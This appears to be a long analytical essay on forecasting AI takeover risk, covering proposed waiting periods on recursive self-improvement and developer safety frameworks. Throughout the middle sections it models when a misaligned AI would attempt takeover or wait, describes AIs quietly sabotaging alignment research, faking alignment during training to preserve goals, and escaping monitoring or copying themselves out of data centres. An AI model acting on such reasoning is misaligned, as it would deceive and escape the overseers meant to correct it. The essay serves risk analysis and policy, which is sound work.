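In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson now strongly expects the full automation of AI research to come sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that AI progress would then keep accelerating all the way to superintelligence. A doubling driven by extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any speed-up from the start, but the shortage could still become serious later. Discovering some algorithms may also require larger training runs.

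Forecasts have moved quickly in response. Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that he and his colleagues all now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They calculate that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. On such a schedule, most of the slow defences would come too late. Federal agencies, for instance, have until 2030 to replace their vulnerable cryptography.

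### A wait before a model helps build the next one

If acceleration comes from new models helping to build their successors, one remedy is to delay that help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that companies should slow their progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors, and those build theirs, with no human involvement or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

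Anthropic has meanwhile promised to try a 14-day version. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), found the offer extremely inadequate. If six more generations of models came between the start of runaway self-improvement and the danger he has in mind, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

The full proposal also delays superintelligence less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. On METR's trend, a model two months older has about two-thirds of the newer one's time horizon.

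Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days. This wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous to the proposal. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this.

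Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

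A few months' delay would raise the takeover threshold most if defenders used the time. The proposed rule restricts only the use of a new model to improve future models, so a company could spend the 60 days having the new model search for flaws and write fixes. But many open-source maintainers have taken more than four months to fix the flaws Anthropic reported. The extra time would help organisations that can repair their own systems quickly much more than others.

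The wait also begins too late to contain the model that triggers it. If a jump has already put that model above the takeover threshold, the rule delays an even stronger successor but leaves the dangerous model on the company's computers, available for other work. Two more of Amodei's principles address this problem more directly. One would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The other would place independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could detect a jump months before the public, and their findings could give the agency grounds for a longer wait.

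## When a misaligned AI would choose to act

A danger window is the period when a takeover attempt could succeed, but a misaligned AI would not necessarily act then. It could let the window pass while waiting for better odds, or make a desperate attempt before any window opened.

### What the AI would weigh up

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes the AI as comparing its favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the option it likes most that involves no takeover. He assumes the AI makes plans, sticks to them and cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful, unlike an AI that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes. Its choice then depends on the chance of success, how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be and how good the benign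 alternative is.

Let p be the chance of success and V the value of a successful takeover, after subtracting the AI's dislike of the steps involved. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and B the value of the best cooperative alternative. The AI makes an attempt if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > B,

which is the same as

p > (B − F) / (V − F).

The right-hand side is the AI's break-even chance. In a 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and flee abroad with $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Suppose being rich and on the run is worth 60 to her, allowing for her dislike of lying and stealing, while her present job is worth 40 and prison 0. Her break-even chance is 67%, so she stays honest. If her job worsened until it was worth only 25, her break-even chance would fall to 42% and she would steal.

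An AI's break-even chance determines which takeover threshold matters most for it. If it breaks even at a 25% chance of success, that is the threshold for a 25% chance. A desperate AI that breaks even at 5% would make an attempt at a lower level of capability, and a contented one that breaks even at 90% might keep cooperating far above the 25% threshold.

The value of success also depends on what kind of takeover is possible. Someone who would like to rule a flourishing kingdom may not want to if they can only take it by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Sharing power also makes success less valuable. If sole control is worth 100 to an AI and cooperating with people is worth 30, an equal split among four AIs with different aims might be worth only 25 to each. Even a conspiracy that was certain to succeed would then be worse for each AI than cooperating with people.

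### When takeover is not easy

Carlsmith argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic case for expecting a takeover relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily and by many different paths. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If there are many paths, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes. An AI trained never to lie, for example, might find a plan that requires no lies, or only statements that it doesn't classify as lies. Even a slight preference for the result is then enough for the AI to attempt a takeover.

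In Bostrom's own example, the AI has little to gain from a takeover. It is told to make at least one paperclip, and it takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and that people would destroy the paperclip if a takeover failed. Its break-even chance of success is then 99.9%, so it would attempt a takeover only if it were almost certain to succeed.

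Once takeover is difficult, the AI's particular likes and dislikes matter much more. If every remaining path requires deceiving people, an AI with a strong aversion to deception would have to act against that aversion to take over, and Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might be enough to create it. Closing off paths can therefore make imperfect alignment more useful as well as raise the takeover threshold.

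Superintelligence could still be dangerous. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have an overwhelming advantage if takeoff were very fast. Like Shlegeris, he expects that AI to arrive in a world that weaker AIs have already changed, partly by strengthening the defences around it. But depending on those weaker AIs makes people vulnerable to AIs taking over together, or to many of them separately ceasing to obey. He expects this vulnerability to be much harder to avoid than a single all-powerful system.

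### Acting now or waiting a year

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking over now and an 80% chance of still being in use next year. People are giving it more access, so its chance next year would be 35%. For simplicity, suppose it cares only about success and gets one attempt. Waiting gives it

0.8 × 35% = 28%,

which is better than 20%, so it waits. Now suppose that stronger defences will reduce next year's chance to 20%. Waiting then gives it only 16%, so it acts now.

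| Outcome | Without the stronger defences | With the stronger defences |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's choice | Wait | Act now |
| Successful takeover | 28% | 20% |
| Failed attempt | 52% | 80% |
| Replaced before it can act | 20% | 0% |

The stronger defences bring the attempt forward by a year but make a takeover by this AI less likely. A defence that lowers only next year's odds can't make a takeover more likely, because the AI picks the better of two options, and making one of them worse can't improve its best result. But people may be worse off if failed attempts are very destructive, because a failed attempt becomes much more likely.

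An AI can also act while its chances are still improving. An AI with an 80% chance of surviving each year gains by waiting another year only if its chance of success grows by more than a quarter. If its chances in five successive years would be 10%, 15%, 21%, 25% and 27%, it does best to act in the third year, at 21%. A forecaster who expected it to wait for its best odds would predict the attempt two years too late.

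Defences that an AI can see coming but that are not yet in place, such as US federal agencies' switch to new cryptography by 2030, give it the most reason to act early. If defenders could instead lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover to 15% if it acted now and 20% if it acted next year, waiting would again be slightly better for the AI, and defenders would have another year to find out that it was misaligned.

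### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

In a 2025 interview with Ryan Greenblatt, 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin suggested that a misaligned AI might wait because AIs will become a larger part of the economy and control more physical power, or hurry because its developers could replace it with a model that has other aims. Greenblatt thought the strongest reasons to hurry were impatience, fear of other AIs, and fear that people would get organised. People might get enough useful safety research out of the AIs, or become alarmed and respond forcefully.

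He nevertheless thought the most plausible story was perhaps one in which misaligned AIs wait. They quietly undermine alignment research but otherwise do excellent work. Diseases disappear, industry expands and people believe they have solved the alignment problem. The AIs have no reason to act openly until people get in their way, and by then armies and factories may depend on them entirely. People might never find out that the AIs are misaligned. The AIs wait because society's growing dependence on them lowers the takeover threshold.

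How much a misaligned AI fears replacement depends on what its successor would want. In the example with stronger defences, suppose the successor would have a 30% chance of taking over. If the AI is certain that the successor shares its aims, this adds 0.2 × 30%, or 6 percentage points, to the value of waiting, for a total of 22%, so the AI would wait. It would act now only if it thought the chance of shared aims was below two-thirds. Developers who vary their training methods between models could therefore make a misaligned AI less willing to wait, but they could also make it harder for successive models to cooperate.

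Greenblatt hopes to use this impatience to put AIs in a position where they must either make a risky move early or do enough useful work for people to become safer. If an AI moves early and people catch it, they can use the incident to convince others of the danger and to test ways of preventing another. This works only if defences improve faster than AI does. If AI improves faster, its chances improve as it waits, so it has no reason to reveal itself.

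Visibly improving defences can pressure a misaligned AI into attempting a takeover early. The attempt would reveal the misalignment, but provoking it is dangerous if it has a 20% chance of success. The same pressure on an AI with a 1% chance would produce a similar warning at a twentieth of the risk. The best time to visibly improve defences is therefore while AIs are still far below the takeover threshold.

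Greenblatt is much more optimistic if companies pause for an extended period at around the level where AI can run an AI company by itself. Such a pause would encourage the AI to wait by largely removing the threat of replacement, but it would also encourage the AI to act now by giving defences time to improve. If the AI were certain to remain in use, it would wait as long as it expected its chance of success next year to exceed 20%. A pause that was expected to improve defences quickly would therefore need close monitoring from the first day.

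### When cooperation is worth more

The timing example leaves out the AI's option to cooperate. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, failure or replacement 0, and cooperating indefinitely 25. Without the stronger defences, waiting to attack next year is still worth 28, so the AI waits. With them, attacking is worth at most 20, so the AI cooperates, and the defences that brought the attempt forward in the timing example now prevent it. Buterin's hope that partial defences could deter an AI with much to lose rests on this reasoning, which fails for an AI that expects its developers to retire it next month whatever it does.

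Commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that cooperation could greatly benefit even an AI with alien values. An AI that wanted paperclips could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is wasteful and risky, and other AIs would also resist a takeover that threatened their goals. He added that people already live among others who don't share their values, and violent attempts to take over the world have been much rarer than we would expect if conflicting values were enough to cause them.

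One reply to Barnett was that he was only denying that takeover would be easy. He answered that even an easy takeover can be a bad choice if trade offers nearly as much. This is correct, because the break-even chance approaches 100% as B approaches V. But his evidence comes mostly from people who had no realistic way to conquer the world. He also conceded that he was not addressing a peaceful, lawful transfer of control to AIs, which could still leave humanity permanently without power.

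Another commenter expected misaligned AIs to see almost no value in the best benign alternative, since their aims would hardly overlap with people's and nobody could reliably promise them a share of the future. On that view, plans that looked cooperative would often be ways to gain an advantage for later.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs to make cooperation more attractive. It focuses on AIs with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can expect stronger models to make it obsolete, and those models may not share its goals. Developers could donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and help make its successors safe.

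These deals face the obstacles that the political scientist James Fearon used to explain why rational states go to war. Each side has private information, some goods are hard to divide, and neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. An AI that admits to being misaligned to start negotiating has already given away its most valuable secret. AIs are also not legal persons, so they cannot sue over a broken promise. Redwood Research thinks the main bottleneck is making people's promises credible, though it is tentatively optimistic about overcoming it.

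As AIs get stronger, people must promise them much more to make up for their distrust. Suppose again that success is worth 100 and failure 0, and that the AI sees only a 25% chance that people will keep their promise. If its chance of takeover is 1%, people must promise something worth more than 4 to make a deal the better option. At a 20% chance, they must promise more than 80, which is most of what the AI could gain by force. Bargaining is therefore most promising before a danger window opens. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends the simpler measure that developers consider granting an AI's unintended wishes if these are harmless and take few resources to grant, as long as they have not caught the AI behaving dangerously.

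### An AI that ignores its successors

An AI may never compare its odds of success this year with next year's. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that very superhuman AIs would probably scheme in a fairly coherent way, but might instead just try to get high scores on their tasks, which he thinks could also lead to takeover. An AI that cared only about its current score would have no reason to worry about its replacement, so better defences in the future wouldn't make it act sooner. It might act whenever a task gave it an opportunity, and a rising threshold would only make it more likely to fail.

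*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* points out that an AI may be able to explain the long-term consequences of its actions without giving them weight when it acts. It also notes evidence that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those versions as their future selves. An AI that really regarded its successor as itself would have much less reason to act before being replaced.

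The clearest published example comes from Højmark and Newman (2026) at Apollo Research, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts from standard tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes based its decisions partly on what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nobody had prompted it to think this way, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

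This is only limited evidence that an AI would time a takeover attempt around its replacement. It comes from one model, GLM-5.3, which reasoned this way only occasionally, and about the effects of training rather than seizing power. The model also seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could lead a model with bad goals to preserve them by behaving well during training, then pursue them afterwards.

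Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking, as the model learned during training to think in more and more detail about how developers would judge its answers. If so, an AI that starts out caring only about its score could later make plans that take its successors into account, and tests of its early versions would be weak evidence of how patient the finished model would be.

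## How a fixed threshold misleads forecasters, and what to estimate instead

Many forecasts measure AI against a society that never changes. This error is separate from the hard problem of guessing when a misaligned AI would act, and it comes earlier. It can put the start of the danger too early or too late, and exaggerate how long the danger lasts and how much risk builds up.

Karnofsky's calculation shows how a forecast can date the danger too early. He compared the AIs of 2036 with today's society, but if defenders adopt AI they can trust before then, human-level AIs may no longer be able to take over. Kokotajlo replied to Buterin that misaligned AIs would control nearly all the new technology. That may be wrong, but it is a forecast of society's defences, which Karnofsky's calculation lacks.

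In other forecasts, the danger is permanent once it begins. Scott Alexander estimates how soon after AGI people would lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI, and his estimate is a curve that can only rise. It cannot show people losing that chance in 2031 and regaining it in 2034, once trustworthy AIs guard the important networks and laboratories. Alexander may think a recovery is too unlikely to matter, and he would probably be right if the AI were far beyond human ability, but readers can't tell from the curve whether he made that judgement.

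A forecaster who assumes permanent danger will also overestimate the total risk. In the two-curve model, the ten-year risk was 53% with a fixed threshold and 18% when defences came late but caught up. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually end in loss of control. That follows if the hazard rate never falls below some minimum above zero. But if the rate starts at 5% a year and improving defences halve it every two years, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is only about 13%.

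A fixed threshold can also lead forecasters to expect the danger too late. Forecasts of AGI often ignore adoption, because they predict what AI could do and not what people will let it do. Suppose AGI arrives in 2033, but in 2029 a government hands control of its power grid and military logistics to much weaker AI and lays off the staff who used to run them. An AI well short of AGI might then be able to take over, and a forecaster watching only for AGI could expect the danger four years too late.

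### Quiet years and uninstalled defences

When AI passes a supposed danger point and nothing terrible happens, the quiet period is usually only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Some sceptics dismissed such a warning in 2026 after the uneventful release of GPT-5.5. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model is equally likely to create a hazard rate of 10% a year or no hazard. Three quiet years should lower the chance that the hazard is real only from 50% to 43%, and it would take 22 quiet years to lower it to 10%. If a misaligned AI would spend the first three years waiting for better odds, those years should not change the estimate.

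Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a similar inference. When judging whether a model's safeguards are strong enough, the company may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events", and a low incidence can justify weaker safeguards. This makes sense for criminals, who attack often and leave a long record, but the framework also applies it to misalignment, where a clean record is much less informative.

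People who expect the threshold to rise tend to make a different mistake. They count defences that are possible but not installed, such as Buterin's measures against airborne disease or the new encryption standards that many organisations have yet to adopt. A defence belongs in a forecast from the date when the people who need it will have it. If an attacker can get in through one unprotected organisation, that is the date when the last important organisation installs the defence.

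### The point of no return

People trying to reduce AI risk also need to estimate the day they will lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo defined this day as the point of no return in 2020, partly with career planning in mind. Someone whose training will become useful in ten years needs to know whether it will be too late by then, and they can't work that out from the date on which AIs gain political control.

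Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody can align it, and there is too little time to persuade rivals not to build their own. In the second, fairly weak AIs are spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. He added that people might lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that this might already have begun.

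AI in the economy is the example most relevant to a rising threshold, because the adoption that strengthens defences can also make AI politically impossible to restrict. In a hypothetical world that adopts AI slowly, takeover becomes possible in 2031, and governments can impose strict controls until then. In a world that adopts AI quickly throughout the economy, stronger defences delay that possibility until 2036, but from 2029 too many voters and companies depend on AI for any government to restrict it. If strict controls take two years to prepare, governments must start by 2029 in the slow world and by 2027 in the fast one, even though takeover becomes possible five years later there.

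Nobody can observe a point of no return directly, and it may be less final than the name suggests. For example, political opposition to controls could collapse after a frightening incident. Forecasters should therefore estimate a range of dates for the point of no return, as with takeover itself.

### A survey that leaves out society's defences

In February 2026, attendees of a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, answered a survey about the future of AI. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

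The question about AGI defined it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The question about risk specified only the outcome and the deadline, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about how well society would be defended in 2033 or 2060.

Their comments suggest these assumptions varied. One respondent could not see how humans would keep control of something far more intelligent than they are, which would make most defences irrelevant. Another expected national security agencies to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism in the near term. A third saw information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the ways to avoid takeover risk.

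Three people could all answer 25% for very different reasons. Ana expects a constant hazard rate of 0.43% a year from 2033 to 2100. Ben expects 2.9% a year for the first ten years, after which defences catch up and the danger ends. Chloe thinks there is a 25% chance that superintelligence will make every defence useless and takeover certain, and sees no risk otherwise. By 2043, Ana expects only a 4% chance of catastrophe, while Ben expects the full 25%. If better defences halved the length of Ben's dangerous period, his estimate would fall to 13%, but Chloe's would stay at 25%. The survey's median cannot show how much improving defences would reduce the risk, or when.

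Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, although the correlation was weak. A rising threshold would produce this pattern, because later AGI leaves more time for defences, but so would a general tendency to worry about AI, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The respondents were also self-selected. The 25% figure covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not just takeover.

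Two more questions would have supplied much of the missing information: what the risk would be if society's defences stayed as they are today, and what it would be if every defence that governments and companies now plan were in place by 2033. The difference between each respondent's two answers would show how much they expect defences to matter.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies must also make assumptions about society when deciding which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Three leading developers assess some capabilities against a past state of the world. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives novices in creating known biological or chemical threats with a "baseline of tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind measures the harm from misuse against "a baseline without generative AI". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*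 (2026), Anthropic considers whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Fixed baselines help a company notice when small steps add up to a large danger. If it compared each model only with the one before, each step could look minor. But these baselines mainly describe the tools available to an attacker and give little information about how well society could withstand the attack.

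None of the three frameworks explicitly raises a capability threshold as outside defences improve, but some of the wording has that effect. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. As those systems become more secure, a model needs more skill to qualify. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model. By September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. A model with the same skills might not meet it in 2029, which would be reasonable if hardened systems had improved. But missing the threshold would be weak evidence that a hospital with old servers was safe from the model, and an AI seeking control could look for the weakest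 route.

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so stronger defences could raise it too. Future defences also affect how carefully the company must protect a model from theft. The company argues in its framework that very high security is probably unnecessary for a model with dangerous hacking skills, because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". A potential defence protects nobody until someone installs it, so this reasoning risks counting defences too soon. The company is more cautious about models that can fully automate AI research. It recommends exceptional security for them because their theft could be catastrophic "if there is no effective way of defending" against the systems that might follow.

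Anthropic comes closest to recognising that dependence can lower the threshold. Its table of dangers has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. An AI with only "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge may qualify if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. It must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to AI used inside major AI companies, and later perhaps to AI in government. A company could cross it just by giving an existing model more access.

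### When a movable threshold becomes an excuse

A company that wants to release a model has an interest in believing that society is ready for it. Existing frameworks allow developers to relax their safeguards, though usually because of what rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, since its own model would then add less risk.

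Each company can defend this reasoning for itself, but together such rules could let companies weaken safeguards as the world becomes more dangerous. A rising threshold would justify relaxing safeguards only as the world becomes safer.

Companies can also change commitments that become hard to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. Anthropic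 did not claim that society had become safer, but a promise that depends on a company's own view of society's defences would be even easier to relax, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

Timing also matters, because a strict rule is harder to write once a company has a valuable model that the rule might restrict. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, shortly after it had found that Astra might be at that level. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the rewrite doesn't prove bad faith.

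Small changes in a threshold's wording can matter too. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was also about double, so the exact wording could decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

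OpenAI now proposes a threshold that is meant to change over time. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would need safeguards before each increase in capability. The limits would change as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

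Outside checks would help. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's rules, finds that they still rely on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Before testing a model, a developer could instead publish its rule for moving a threshold, count only defences already in use and let an independent body measure them. For example, it might treat a certain hacking skill as less dangerous once 90% of hospitals install critical updates within two weeks. The same rule should lower the threshold if hospitals lose the ability to work without AI.

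### A forecast of both attack and defence

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, shows how to forecast both defense and attack. For defense, Dean uses RAND's five security levels. Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For attack, he forecasts a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long a top team of five professionals would need. He then estimates the chance that OpenBrain's best AI could seize enough of the company's servers to run work unmonitored, or copy itself to computers the company doesn't control.

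| Date | Security level protecting the model | Hacking horizon | Chance of running unmonitored work | Chance of copying itself out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3 | 5 hours | 1% | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 3 | 24 hours | 5% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 4 | 400 hours | 30% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 5 | 200,000 hours | 80% | 30% |

Security improves by two levels in a year, but the AI's chances still rise steeply because its hacking horizon grows 40,000-fold. The better defences do lower those chances. About ten people polled at a security workshop thought an AI would need a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours to escape from a level 4 data centre. DeepCent's AI has a horizon of 4,000 hours in December 2027, so Dean says it would have had a 50% chance of copying itself out at level 4. He cuts this to 10% because DeepCent has reached level 5. He does not cut it further because an AI inside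 the data centre might notice flaws that outsiders miss, or plant weaknesses in security code that people ask it to write.

These numbers come from small polls and bold extrapolations, but critics can see exactly which ones to dispute and can check them against new events. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model may not meet Dean's definition of running unmonitored work, but it is a good reason to reconsider an estimate as low as 1%.

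The forecast's main limitation is that it covers only cyber conflict. Dean tentatively expects that in 2028 cyber conflict between the two countries will approach a balance that favours defence. *AI 2027* has no comparable forecast for the detection of engineered diseases, defence against drones or resistance to persuasion, although its ending depends on them. Estimates for these defences would have either answered much of Buterin's objection or shown that he was right.

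### A procedure for forecasting takeover

A takeover forecast can extend Dean's method to society as a whole by combining two forecasts, one of what the strongest AI will be able to do each year, including unreleased models, and one of the defences that will actually be in use. Ideally, different people would make the two forecasts, so that one person's general optimism or pessimism does not determine both. The defence forecast should cover each route to takeover separately and include anything that lowers the threshold, such as AI control of weapons or the loss of staff who can work without AI.

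The forecaster then states the defence lag for each route in months. A claim that hospitals will run security tools twelve months behind the frontier can be checked, unlike a vague phrase such as "defences will adapt". The lag matters most if takeoff is fast, so the forecaster estimates it separately for fast and slow takeoff.

The next step is to estimate the risk in each year, given that no takeover has happened before then. For example, if a misaligned AI has a 40% chance of attempting a takeover in 2029 and the attempt has a 50% chance of success, the risk for that year is 20%. The table uses invented numbers and gives fast takeoff a 30% chance.

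| Year | Risk that year if takeoff is fast | Risk that year if takeoff is slow | Overall chance that takeover happens that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2028 | 10% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 2029 | 20% | 2% | 6.7% |
| 2030 | 10% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 2031 | 5% | 1% | 1.6% |

The total over five years is 16%, and about three-quarters of it comes from fast takeoff. A reader who disagrees with one estimate can change it and keep the rest. If fast takeoff had a 60% chance, the total would rise to 26%. If quicker adoption of defences halved the fast-takeoff risk in 2029 and 2030, the total would fall to 13%. The forecaster should estimate the point of no return separately, because the table does not show how long people will still be able to act.

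Finally, the forecaster states in advance which observations would change the estimate and by how much. For example, if METR's time horizon began to double every two months, the chance of fast takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. If, by the end of 2027, maintainers had fixed half of the flaws Anthropic reported, the assumed lag for software might fall from twelve months to six. If they had fixed less than a quarter, it might rise to eighteen.

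Forecasters need a separate test of how much institutions depend on AI. A ministry or grid operator could try to work without AI for a week and publish the result. If it failed after succeeding the year before, forecasters should lower their estimate of the takeover threshold, even if AI had not improved.
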